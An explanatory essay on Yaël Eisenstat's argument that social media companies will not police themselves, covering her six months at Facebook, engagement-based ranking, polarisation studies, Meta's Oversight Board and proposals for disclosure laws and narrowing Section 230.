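# Yaël Eisenstat's critique of self-governance and voluntary commitments by technology companies

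## Who is Yaël Eisenstat, and why does she think technology companies will not police themselves?

Yaël Eisenstat is an American technology policy expert and former CIA officer who became a prominent critic of Facebook after working there for six months in 2018. She argues that technology companies will not restrain themselves when restraint would lose them money or political favour, so elected governments have to hold them to account. Her argument is based on social media companies, but it is now relevant more widely because AI companies also write many of their own safety rules.

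Eisenstat spent the first part of her career in national security. She was a diplomat in Kenya a few years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, worked on counterextremism as a CIA officer, and advised Vice President Joe Biden. She left government in 2013, and around 2015 she came to see the breakdown of civil discourse at home as a bigger threat than the ones she had followed abroad. Her writing and speaking on that subject led to her job at Facebook. Later she ran the Center for Technology and Society at the Anti-Defamation League, a US civil rights group, and directed policy at the Cybersafety Research Center in New York. According to her website, she is now chief executive of the NGO Information Sharing and Analysis Center (NGO-ISAC), through which US nonprofits warn each other of digital threats and help each other defend against them.

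Her argument is about who makes and enforces the rules. Under self-governance, also called self-regulation, a company writes the rules for its own conduct, applies them and judges whether it has kept them. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. External accountability means scrutiny and consequences from bodies the company neither appoints nor controls, such as legislatures, regulators, courts and independent researchers. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made a voluntary commitment in April 2018 when he assured US senators that he would take election integrity more seriously, and Eisenstat took a job that was supposed to help keep that commitment.

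### Six months at Facebook

Facebook recruited Eisenstat during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy was found to have obtained data on tens of millions of users without their consent. She told Slate's Lizzie O'Leary in *A Former Facebook Insider on Why It's So Hard*, in 2019, that the final offer came one minute after Zuckerberg finished testifying. She was to be head of Global Elections Integrity Operations and build a new team. The job covered only political advertising, while other staff handled elections in the News Feed and in public policy. She disliked this split because many users cannot tell an ad from an ordinary post.

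She started in June. On her second day, in her first meeting with her new boss, she learned that her title would be "Manager" instead. She recalled in her 2020 TED talk, *Dear Facebook, this is how you're breaking democracy*, that her job description also changed and she lost her place in decision-making meetings.

She then asked on an internal discussion group why Facebook used outside fact-checkers on some ordinary posts but not on ads. Engineers and product managers replied with ideas, but nobody more senior took up the question. She was careful to tell O'Leary that she had asked why the company couldn't check ads, without claiming that it should. Business Insider reported that she still met resistance from higher up and was accused of "creating confusion".

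Her largest project was a plan against voter suppression, which she later described most fully in *How to combat online voter suppression*, a June 2020 Brookings article. As the midterm elections approached, her team and several other offices proposed scanning political ads for false claims about voting procedures, which Facebook did not do. Opponents wanted to wait for data on how common such ads were and whether a solution would work worldwide. Eisenstat answered that every election has its own local conditions, so waiting for a global solution meant never acting, and that even one misleading ad, sold by Facebook at a profit, could do serious damage. The company rejected the plan, and she left in November.

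Eisenstat's explanation of why Facebook rejected her plan has changed. In the Brookings article, she wrote that the reasons had seemed at the time to be "typical tech company operational priorities". A year later, in *Believe Me, Mark Zuckerberg Isn’t Going to Police Himself*, for The Daily Beast, she wrote that her proposals had conflicted with a decision not to fact-check Donald Trump, the person with the most power to regulate the company. Facebook's leaders had made that decision before they hired her, she wrote, but had not yet announced it. In NPR's *Ex-Facebook employee says company has known about disinformation problem for years* (2021), she placed the decision around the time she worked there and said the company had "pushed out" someone with her ideas; elsewhere she writes simply that she left. These accounts are more or less compatible, but she inferred the political motive afterwards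 and does not report that anyone told her about it.

Facebook has left her account largely unanswered. It did not immediately respond when Business Insider asked about her November 2019 Washington Post essay criticising the company. Two years later, a spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, defended the company's conduct around the 2020 election to NPR, including its labels on candidates' posts and its pause on new political ads, but said nothing about 2018. The change of title, the missed meetings and the reasons for rejecting her plan therefore rest on her word. About a year after she left, Facebook announced that it would remove content misrepresenting how to vote, whoever posted it. This fits her side of the dispute, since it suggests that the practical obstacles were not as fixed as her opponents had claimed.

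Stronger support for her warning came in 2021 from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents to US regulators and Congress. The Washington Post (2021) reported on slides from February 2020 in which staff rated the remaining risk from misinformation in ads as "high", even if the company were to "execute perfectly" the remedies it was considering. Staff expected political advertisers to use Facebook's targeting tools to send false claims to vulnerable communities, as Eisenstat had feared. The slides date from more than a year after she left, so they support her judgment of the danger but don't show how her managers treated her.

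The same documents also contain a defence of the company's choice on its merits. Samidh Chakrabarti, who then led Facebook's civic integrity work, told colleagues that Zuckerberg himself had decided against further limits on targeting because they would hurt get-out-the-vote drives and other campaigns too much. Eisenstat accepts a version of this argument. She opposed a complete ban on political ads because she thought it would favour incumbents, who already have access to the media.

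### The argument from incentives

Eisenstat thinks her experience was typical of how such companies work. Put in order, her argument runs like this:

1. A social media company sells advertising, so it needs people to stay on its site and to give up the data by which advertisers target them.
2. Material that provokes strong emotion holds attention best. An algorithm that maximises engagement will therefore spread inflammatory and false content.
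3. The company also needs the goodwill of politicians who could regulate it, so it goes easy on them when they break its rules.
4. Investors reward the resulting growth, and no US law compels the company to protect elections or public debate.
5. The company will therefore adjust its content rules at the margins and leave the profitable design alone until someone forces it to change.

"To be frank, why should they?" she asked in the TED talk. Thousands of Facebook employees, she said, sincerely believed that their product made the world better, but nobody there discussed how the company designed its whole system and made money from it.

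The claim about inflammatory content concerns amplification, which is a platform's choice, usually made by algorithm, to show content to more people. The Haugen documents describe this in detail. In 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". According to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, a "like" earned a post one point, a plain reshare or a reaction such as "Love" or "Angry" earned five, and a comment earned 15, or 30 if it included a photo, video or link. Users who commented to object to a post therefore helped it spread. By December 2019 a Facebook researcher was warning that people were posting "ever more outrageous things" to collect comments and reactions. One Polish party told Facebook that the party's social media team had gone from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. In memos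 that The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained, Facebook's data scientists found misinformation and violent content "inordinately prevalent" among reshared posts.

Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of global policy management, denied in Fortune (2021) that the company had put engagement ahead of safety. She could have cited Facebook's decision to reduce the weight of the "Angry" reaction in its ranking system. The company cut it from five points to 1.5 and then, in September 2020, to zero, though no law required this. Self-governance can therefore produce real changes to a ranking system, although this one took more than two years.

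Eisenstat's favourite example of a change that did not last is a prompt Twitter introduced before the 2020 election, which asked users to add a comment before they retweeted. It was meant to add "friction", a small delay that gives people time to think. In PEN America's *These Disinformation Trends Worry Expert Yaël Eisenstat* (2024), she said that, as she understood it, the prompt slowed the spread of falsehoods, and that Twitter dropped it after the election because slower users are bad for business. Twitter said at the time that the prompt had not produced the reflection it was meant to, since most of the added comments were only a few words long. Both explanations may be true, so the example is weaker than she makes it sound.

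The best evidence for the claim about political favour is *Political Influences on Content Policy*, an internal memo that a departing Facebook employee wrote in December 2020. He wrote that the communications and public policy teams often blocked changes that could harm powerful political actors. In July 2020, for instance, someone vetoed changes to group recommendations because the loss of traffic might lead to accusations of bias during the election. The Irish Times' *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules* adds that staff had exempted publishers from penalties for repeated misinformation because the publishers were "sensitive" or likely to retaliate, and that almost all the beneficiaries in the United States were conservative. A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that the company had spent $13 billion on safety and had more than 40,000 people working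 on it. The company also denied that it had withheld News Feed changes because of their effect on any one party. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* contrasts that denial with internal documents.

The memo complicates Eisenstat's case because its author seems to have regarded advertising, where she worked, as the one area where Facebook already kept enforcement separate from its political staff. But her complaint was about the content of the rules, which a separate enforcement team could not change.

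Eisenstat is mostly right about the law. Section 230, a US statute of 1996, shields internet companies from most liability for what their users post. She thinks this made sense for services that merely host content, but objects to extending the same protection to companies that choose what each user sees. Her conclusion that companies must be "forced" is somewhat too strong. By her own account in the Brookings article, Facebook strengthened its voter suppression rules in June 2020 under pressure from advertisers, employees and civil rights groups, with no new statute. Such pressure can work, but it depends on public attention, and by 2024 she was telling PEN America that the companies were "backsliding".

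### Tech exceptionalism

Eisenstat thinks an ideology kept governments from stepping in long ago to counter these incentives, as they did in other industries. In *The Myth of Tech Exceptionalism*, she and Nils Gilman, then chief operating officer of the Berggruen Institute, use the term "tech exceptionalism" for the belief that technology firms deserve lighter rules than everyone else because they mean well and will invent things nobody can yet imagine.

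One defence Eisenstat and Gilman attack is "We do more good than harm". Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, used a version of it when he compared social media to cars, which kill people but create more value than they destroy. They point out that cars are among the most heavily regulated products in America and Europe. They call the defence unquantifiable and also irrelevant, since the usefulness of plastics does not entitle chemical companies to poison rivers.

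The other defence appeals to the future. Calling a company "tech", they argue, encourages people to weigh its present harms against benefits it has only promised. Investors already think this way. They valued Tesla above seven of its largest rivals combined when it had less than 3% of the world car market. The same thinking makes almost any regulation look harmful, because it delays the promised benefits. The label raises a young company's share price and brings lighter regulation for a large one.

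They contrast this with the history of other industries. Upton Sinclair's account of meatpacking and the frauds of the patent medicine trade helped bring about the Food and Drug Administration. The crash of 1929 and the bank failures that followed led to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* spurred the creation of the Environmental Protection Agency. In each case, industry had failed to restrain itself, and most Americans came to accept that government should regulate it.

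Calling the benefits "irrelevant" goes too far. American regulators routinely weigh a product's benefits against its harms when they decide how strictly to regulate it, and a rule that ignored the benefits would often be a bad one. The argument is sounder on who should do the weighing. Eisenstat and Gilman want elected representatives to do it, whereas a company that announces its own net benefit has made that judgment itself. The historical comparison is also imperfect, because nobody could seriously dispute the harm done by rotten meat and failed banks, while researchers do dispute whether social media causes political polarisation, the harm Eisenstat most often attributes to it.

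### Does social media polarise people?

In her TED talk, Eisenstat acknowledged that anger and distrust are old in America, but said that social media had "dramatically tipped the scales". The largest tests of this claim were run around the 2020 US election, when academics and researchers at Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, altered the feeds of consenting users and surveyed them about their politics.

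Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for three months. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. Neither their political attitudes nor their hostility to the other party measurably changed. A companion experiment that removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds also found no change in polarisation, although participants saw much less political news and knew less about it. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut what users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and again found no measurable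 effect on attitudes.

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott and colleagues went further and paid people to leave the platforms. They compared users who deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the vote with users who did so for one week, and found that the longer break barely changed polarisation. But in an earlier experiment, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and three other economists had found that people who gave up Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterms, the election Eisenstat was hired to protect, ended up less polarised in their views on issues and less informed about the news.

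These results count against the strong form of her claim, but they have limits. Three months is short compared with a decade of use, and an experiment on individuals cannot detect changes in how parties and newspapers behave, such as the Polish party's turn to negative posts. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also showed that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study period, so the ordinary feed in the comparison contained less misinformation than usual. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" because Meta controlled the data and the access.

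Newer experiments on X, formerly Twitter, have found larger effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension that did not require the company's consent. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, they moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 people. Seeing more of these posts made people's feelings towards the other party colder by roughly two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing fewer made them warmer by a similar amount. The researchers compare that shift to about three years of change in the American population. Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the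 algorithm on or off did not significantly change hostility between the parties, but turning it on moved users' opinions on several issues in a conservative direction. Turning it off did not move them back, apparently because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. If Facebook works in the same way, the 2020 experiments could have missed an effect that had already happened.

On this evidence, what a feed contains can affect how people feel about their opponents, but ranking by engagement has at most a modest average effect, which varies by platform. Eisenstat overstates this effect when she describes algorithms as feeding users "poison". This weakens her case for redesigning the feed, because a company that won't give up revenue for a small and uncertain benefit has not obviously failed to govern itself.

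Much of the rest of Eisenstat's argument does not depend on polarisation. An ad with the wrong election date harms the voter who believes it, even if it polarises no one. Exempting powerful politicians from the rules is unfair to everyone else on the platform, even if nobody's opinions change. Drawing on evidence gathered by the January 6 committee, which investigated the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, Just Security (2023) reported that poor moderation and opaque, inconsistent policies seemed to have contributed more to the attack than recommendation algorithms did. That shifts the blame from the engagement algorithm towards the company's handling of its own rules, which Eisenstat saw from the inside.

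## Why do safety teams and Meta's Oversight Board not satisfy her?

Eisenstat thinks most of the damage comes from the design of Facebook's product and the way it makes money. In her view, the employees who enforce Facebook's rules can't change either of these, and neither can the independent board that Facebook has paid for since 2020 to review some of its decisions.

### Safety teams

A company's trust-and-safety team writes and enforces rules against harmful uses of its product. Eisenstat considers many of these staff sincere and does not blame them. In *Zuckerberg vs. Democracy*, written for The Bulwark in January 2025, she recalled that engineers and programme managers across Facebook had built and supported her plan against voter suppression. Such staff can change what an ad is allowed to say, but not the ranking system or the sale of targeted advertising, and executives can overrule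 or dismiss them.

Many executives have since done so, beginning with Elon Musk when he bought Twitter in late 2022. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *'We Want You To Be A Proud Boy'* notes that most major social media companies laid off safety staff in 2022 and 2023, and Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* reports that layoffs continued at Meta, Google and Microsoft in 2025. Tech Policy Press' *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* recounts that executives had started to treat the teams as a cost after the pandemic boom in technology shares ended and while the American right was accusing platforms of censorship. Eisenstat expects self-governance to give way to this kind of financial and political pressure. Still, technology companies were cutting jobs of many kinds at the time, and Meta has moved some safety work to automated systems, so job losses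 are only a rough guide to how much protection users have lost.

Eisenstat returned to the cuts in June 2026 in *Political Violence in the Digital Age*, a report she wrote with Justin Hendrix, the editor of the nonprofit publication Tech Policy Press. In *What Online Platforms Can and Must Do*, their summary of the report, Eisenstat and Hendrix (2026) write that thousands of safety workers were laid off in recent years while the federal government's defences against foreign influence operations deteriorated. As a result, they write, the country entered the 2026 midterms with more serious online threats than ever and fewer protections than at any time in the past decade.

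To write the report, they convened former technology company employees, policymakers and academics, and they published the recommendations on which the group agreed. Hendrix (2026), in *Nine Things Platforms Could Do Now to Help Blunt Political Violence*, names the members, who included Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, the extremism researcher J.M. Berger and Stephen Richer, a former elected recorder of Maricopa County. The recommendations therefore rest on expert judgment. Most of the nine assume that a company will prepare for violence in advance, with specialist staff, threat assessments and a plan for dangerous posts that go viral. The main ones ask companies to:

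- publish clear policies on elections, incitement, harassment and AI-generated deception, enforce them consistently, and temporarily slow the spread of inflammatory posts during a crisis;
- apply the same rules to every user, however influential, and let nobody earn money from content that incites violence;
- respond faster when users report threats, especially threats to people in imminent danger;
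- reduce the algorithmic and financial rewards for dangerous content, partly by redesigning recommendation systems.

A well-staffed safety team could do most of this if management let it, which suggests that Eisenstat wants such teams restored even though she doesn't think they are enough. Redesigning recommendation systems is different, because it could cost the company revenue and only its leaders can order it.

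### How the Oversight Board works

Zuckerberg first suggested something "almost like a Supreme Court" for Facebook in April 2018, about a week before he testified to the Senate. The Oversight Board began work in the autumn of 2020. It takes appeals from users who have exhausted the company's own appeals process and cases the company refers to it.

Facebook did not keep the power to appoint the board's members. Under the plan in its *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), the company would choose a few initial members, who would help choose the rest. The board would then lead the search for its future members, and a trust would formally appoint them. According to Facebook's *Capturing Feedback* (2019), the trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how he or she decided a case. But Facebook selected the individual trustees,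 according to Lawfare. The company also funded the trust with $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take this money back, but it can decline to add more.

Meta has promised to obey the board's ruling on the post in dispute and, where feasible, to treat identical posts in a similar context the same way. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but does not have to follow. Even the commitment to obey the "binding" rulings is voluntary. The Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek (2024) points out in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that the rulings have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do.

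The board cannot review much of Meta's business. Douek lists advertising, groups, amplification and platform features among the subjects it had no power to review. It also generally cannot hear cases in which Meta removed a post to comply with local law. Eisenstat's 2018 plan concerned political advertising, so even if the board had existed then, nobody could have appealed to it when Facebook rejected the plan.

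The board's remit has grown a little, though Douek saw few signs that it would. She listed decisions about accounts among the exclusions, but the board now reviews some of them. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announces a case that Meta itself referred. It concerns an Instagram account that the company disabled because its name contained a racial slur and its profile picture showed Romanian fascist leaders.

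### The Trump ruling

The board's best-known case began when Facebook suspended Donald Trump's accounts on January 7, 2021, the day after the attack on the Capitol, without saying for how long. Two weeks later, Facebook asked the board to review the decision.

On May 5 the Oversight Board upheld the suspension but rejected its indefinite length. Facebook's normal penalties were to remove a post, suspend an account for a fixed period or disable it permanently, and the board found that the company had been wrong to invent a penalty without standards. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proportionate response consistent with the rules for other users. Nick Clegg (2021), in *Oversight Board Upholds Facebook's Decision to Suspend Donald Trump's Accounts*, replied for the company that the board had not specified how long the penalty should be. That decision was left to Facebook, which eventually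 set the suspension at two years and let Trump return in early 2023.

The board had also sent Facebook 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part, according to Tech Policy Press' *Facebook Oversight Board Punts Ultimate Trump Decision Back to Facebook*. Some of the unanswered questions were about how the news feed and other features affected the visibility of Trump's posts, and whether Facebook had studied, or planned to study, the role of those design choices in the events of January 6. Others were about the company's contacts with government officials and the effect of the suspension on advertising. Good Authority's *Yes, Facebook's oversight board upheld Trump's suspension, but here's the bigger issue* reports that Facebook cited privacy, relevance and attorney-client privilege among its reasons for refusing. Facebook has promised to give the board the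 information it reasonably needs, but the company seems to decide for itself what is reasonable.

Eisenstat responded the same day in The Daily Beast. She thought the board was right to uphold the suspension and agreed with several of its recommendations, especially that users who can do the most harm should face more scrutiny than others. She added that she and many others had been recommending this for years.

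She objected to the board's role. Facebook had chosen its members, nobody had elected them, and the public could not hold them to account, "no matter how impressive the board members might be". She also thought the case focused on the wrong question, which was whether Facebook should have removed Trump. She wanted to know why the company had let him break its rules for so long and how its own tools had helped to spread lies about the election. She gave the board credit for raising some of these matters with Facebook, but it could not make the company answer. She thought the board helped Facebook deflect responsibility, because the public would argue about the board's verdict instead of about the company. The board had made a similar complaint, writing that by imposing a vague penalty and then referring the case, Facebook "seeks to avoid its responsibilities".

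The claim that Facebook chose the members was fair in 2021 but has become less so as the board has filled its own vacancies. In the essay, Eisenstat complains that the board handed the decision back to Facebook and that an unelected board has the final say. Both complaints make sense if neither Facebook nor its board should decide such things. But she calls government regulation of speech itself a "non-starter" and wants lawmakers to regulate tools such as recommendation engines instead. That is a more serious problem for the essay, because somebody outside government must then decide whether a particular politician's post stays up. A board that publishes its reasons is a better candidate than Zuckerberg on his own. Her objections work well against offering the board as a substitute for regulation, but they are weaker against a board that simply hears appeals about posts.

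### What its defenders say

The law professor Kate Klonick watched Facebook build the board and published a long study of the process in 2020. She took no money from the company and signed no non-disclosure agreement. She explained how the board's designers tried to secure its independence through a separate trust and a binding charter. She also thought the board could set a precedent by giving users a right to some fair procedure when a private company judges their speech, which almost no platform had offered.

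*The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, gives the fullest defence of the board. It accepts nearly every fact that critics cite, including the narrow remit, the dependence on Meta's money and an early output of only 12 to 16 decisions a year. It argues, however, that critics are wrong to compare the board with national courts, which have a whole legal system behind them and make it look feeble. The board is much more like international human rights tribunals, which also have only the powers their creators agreed to give them, can hear only a fraction of the complaints they receive and struggle to enforce their rulings.

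Governments would often have refused to create a stronger tribunal, so the choice was between a weak one and none. Many weak tribunals then gained influence by interpreting their powers broadly, following up on their recommendations and giving campaigners rulings to cite. The board has started to do the same. When Meta argued that an appeal was pointless because the company had already reversed its decision, the board heard the case anyway. It has also used recommendations to get around the limits on its remit, for instance by urging Meta to commission a study of how the company's news feed and recommendation algorithms amplify harmful health misinformation.

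This is a good answer to the charge that the board is useless, but a less complete answer to Eisenstat's question of who can force Meta to act against its wishes. The article concedes that Meta can more easily ignore a ruling it dislikes because the board has one creator, whereas a human rights treaty has many member states. Its argument that a weak body is better than none also assumes that nothing stronger is available, but Eisenstat thinks legislatures could provide a stronger check.

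Douek's verdict is more mixed. She credits the board with real independence and with reforms that campaigners had sought for years without success. It has also revealed parts of a moderation system that was otherwise completely opaque. But she thinks its design resembles the way authoritarian governments use courts, giving judges a good deal of independence but keeping them away from anything the regime really cares about. Eisenstat makes much the same complaint about the board's remit.

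Douek also faults the members for things their remit does not excuse. She argues that they have avoided the most controversial questions, have never properly explained what view of free speech guides them, and track whether Meta carries out their recommendations without finding out whether users are better off. The published figures illustrate the last point. On its website, the Oversight Board (2024) counts more than 250 recommendations, 60% of which Meta has implemented or is working on. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* gives more than 300 between 2020 and 2025, with about 75% implemented. Readers cannot tell from either set of figures whether Meta adopted the recommendations that mattered most.

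### Meta changes the rules

On January 7, 2025, two weeks before Trump began his second term, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. The company also relaxed its rules on misinformation and on some speech about minority groups, and switched off many of the automated systems that searched for harmful posts.

In The Bulwark, Eisenstat noted that Zuckerberg had openly asked for Trump's help against foreign regulators, and she concluded that he was offering looser moderation in return. She also cited reporting by 404 Media that many Meta employees felt blindsided because no internal policy process had led to the changes. If that reporting is right, the staff whose job was to write the rules had little part in rewriting them. The Oversight Board could not stop the changes either. Meta writes the rules that the board applies, so when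 it loosens a rule, the board has to judge later posts by the looser version, although the board also considers human rights standards.

She did not treat the end of fact-checking as a great loss in itself. It had never been perfect, she wrote, and corrections seldom reach people who have already seen a false post boosted by the algorithm. Stray and Sneider (2025), in *Meta Dropped Fact-Checking Because of Politics*, agree with her that the motive was political but are more critical of the programme, which they think never won enough trust or covered enough posts to work well. Meta's new hate speech rules worried her more. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a 2026 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that seems to support her concern. But the group's researchers linked the rise in hate speech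 and threats both to looser policies and to users seeing more political content, so the new rules may not account for all of it.

The Oversight Board (2026) was still criticising Meta two weeks before the 2026 midterms, when it condemned "recurring enforcement failures" in the company's election work. Meta had wrongly removed an Instagram account belonging to the "No Kings" protest movement in the United States, and it had restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board had asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election work performed, but the company still had not done so. Eisenstat usually complains that Facebook is too lenient with powerful politicians, whereas these were cases of excessive enforcement, but they support her view that outsiders can't check the company's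 work without better data.

The board's future has become uncertain. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's budget, was referring fewer questions to it and might stop funding it after 2028. The following month Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the board, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta would keep paying through 2028, and praised the company's "leadership". The new funding was $13 million, according to MediaPost, whereas in 2024 Meta had committed at least $30 million a year. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta had not yet paid all the money for 2028 because the two sides had not agreed on what the board should become.

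Eisenstat's fear about dependence was therefore partly right. Meta's funding has not kept the board silent, as the October statement shows, but the company can shrink the board or let it close without violating any of its rulings.

### Why she still makes recommendations

The same questions apply to Eisenstat's own record. In 2020 she joined the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a group of Facebook's critics who took their name to mock the official board. Its members were also unelected. They had appointed themselves and had no power over the company. She can fairly answer that it was a pressure group, which took no money from Facebook and did not claim to decide anyone's case. But neither board could make Facebook answer questions, and Facebook had at least promised to obey the official board's rulings on individual posts.

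More oddly, she keeps writing voluntary recommendations for companies she does not expect to follow them. Before the 2020 election, she and Daniel Kreiss, a communication scholar, gathered experts to tell platforms how to protect it. In *Tech Platforms Must Do More to Avoid Contributing to Potential Political Violence*, Eisenstat, Hendrix and Kreiss (2024) admit that the platforms largely ignored that advice. They then offer seven more recommendations, several of which reappear among the nine from 2026.

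Eisenstat wants to build a public record. After an act of violence with links to social media, she and Hendrix write, executives often argue that it is unfair to hold their companies largely responsible. A dated list of practical steps makes it harder for them to claim that they could not have foreseen the danger. In 2024 she and her co-authors still hoped that growing demands for accountability would prompt the platforms to behave better. By 2026 she and Hendrix wrote that they did not expect companies to do the right thing "without the proper regulatory and business incentives in place". A record of ignored warnings can embarrass a company, but it will have little other effect unless a court, a regulator or a legislature is able and willing to use it.

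## What outside accountability does she want instead?

Eisenstat wants legislatures to give courts, regulators and researchers the power to examine technology companies and penalise them. She doesn't want any government to decide what people may say online, so she distinguishes a user's speech from how the company recommends, targets and amplifies it. She defended this distinction most fully in July 2024, when she debated lawyers and an industry representative before congressional staff at the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's *Tech Platforms and the 1st Amendment* (2024).

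Suppose a user writes that an election has moved to Wednesday, and the platform recommends the post to a million people who don't follow that user. Eisenstat would hold the user responsible for writing the post. She would not hold the company responsible for hosting it, but the company would have to answer for recommending it, because its own system spread the post. The company might have to disclose how the system selects posts, open the system to auditors or defend the recommendation in court.

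The example also shows where the distinction is hard to draw. The system would have treated an accurate post with the same number of comments the same way, so the recommendation did harm only because the post was false. A court would therefore have to judge the post in order to judge the company. The distinction is clearer for features that work the same way whatever the content, such as autoplay, and for material that no user wrote. Eisenstat told the panel, for instance, that Meta's software had automatically generated pages for ISIS. She also accepted that some recommendations are expressive and others are not, and said that telling people what they might like is different from telling a man and a young woman that they should meet.

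### Disclosure and access to data

Eisenstat thinks legislators need evidence before they can write good rules, and the companies hold most of it. She asked the panel's audience to imagine a drug company that sold medicines without safety tests, studied the resulting injuries itself and chose which findings to publish. An audience member objected that drugs are not speech. She conceded that the industries differ but said this did not justify letting social media companies control research into their own effects.

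In *Breaking Open Tech's Black Box*, Eisenstat (2023) called on Congress to require platforms to disclose their content rules, how they enforce them and how their advertising systems work, and to give researchers and outside auditors access to data. She offered as models a federal bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, and California's AB 587, passed in 2022 with the support of the Anti-Defamation League, where she then worked.

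AB 587 required social media companies with revenue above $100 million a year to publish their terms of service and report twice a year to the state's attorney general. According to FIRE's *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the reports had to explain how a company's rules dealt with hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. Companies also had to supply anonymised data on posts they had removed, made less visible or stripped of advertising revenue. Eisenstat thought the law respected the First Amendment because it made companies reveal their rules without telling them which rules to have.

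X sued in September 2023. The trial judge, William Shubb, agreed with California that the disclosures were not unduly burdensome, but the Ninth Circuit reversed him a year later. According to Courthouse News' *X Corp., California reach agreement in free speech case* (2025), the appeals court reasoned that a company reporting on "hate speech" or "disinformation" had to describe its practices in categories the state had chosen, which implied an opinion on whether and how to moderate such content. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test (Tech Policy Press, *X v. Bonta*). In February 2025, California conceded that three provisions violated the First Amendment and agreed to pay X almost $350,000 in legal fees.

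Companies must still publish their terms, report changes to them and describe how their automated moderation works. The law professor Eric Goldman, who opposes such laws, doubts that this will help anyone. In *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, he predicts that company lawyers will write vague descriptions and points out that the attorney general could download the terms from each website.

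Eisenstat was therefore wrong about the law she used as her example, and the provisions California gave up included the data on flagged posts that she had praised. Her broader claim may still be right. Two months before the Ninth Circuit ruled, she told the panel that disclosure rules need not depend on content. A law could make a company report how many people saw each widely shared post and how many of those views came from recommendations. The public would then learn that the platform had sent the false voting post to a million people, without the company having to call it disinformation.

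Steve DelBianco, president of the technology trade group NetChoice, objected on the panel that nobody could force a newspaper to explain why it had rejected a wedding announcement. His objection is strong against laws that make platforms justify individual decisions, as Texas and Florida tried to do, but weaker against requiring totals of this kind.

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act is closer to that model. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026) describes three parts:

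- Independent researchers would submit proposals to the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research. If it approved a project, the company would have to make the research possible, under strict privacy protections.
- Platforms would have to publish a library of their ads, statistics on moderation, real-time data on viral content and descriptions of their ranking algorithms.
- Researchers who automatically collect public information from a platform would have legal protection if they followed privacy safeguards.

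The first part would remove the kind of control Meta had over the 2020 election experiments, since a company could no longer refuse an approved study because it disliked the question. The Knight Institute's *Platform Accountability and Transparency* also supports legal protection for researchers, which is notable because the institute exists to defend free speech. But Congress has not passed the bill. Senators circulated a draft in 2021 and introduced versions in 2022 and 2023. The latest version went to the Senate Commerce Committee on December 1, 2025, according to U.S. Congress' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025).

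After the attack on the Capitol, Eisenstat wanted more than routine disclosure. In The Daily Beast, she called for an investigation by the elected government, or by a public body with full access to the necessary data, and for an audit of whether Facebook's business model and recommendation engines had contributed to it. Investigators could demand answers to the questions Facebook had refused to answer for its Oversight Board. They could also clear the company of some charges, as the January 6 committee's evidence on recommendation algorithms partly did.

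Former employees can tell investigators what to look for, but some technology companies have departing staff sign nondisparagement clauses, promising not to criticise the company. Eisenstat attacked the practice in a Washington Post essay titled *Facebook silences the people who know its operations best*. If courts refused to enforce these clauses, more people could speak as she has, but they would still need proof. She wrote in 2023 that it was "my word against theirs" when she left Facebook, and that changed only when Haugen released internal documents.

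Eisenstat calls disclosure only a first step. It does not force a company to change anything, and its value depends on whether a legislature or court acts on what it reveals.

### Narrowing Section 230

Section 230 often ends a lawsuit before the plaintiff can get evidence from the company. Eisenstat gave the panel an extreme example, in which a platform recommends that a registered sex offender connect with a child, and he then harms the child. She thinks the family should at least be able to find out in court whether the company played a part. Olivier Sylvain, a law professor on the panel, said courts had used Section 230 to throw out broadly similar cases.

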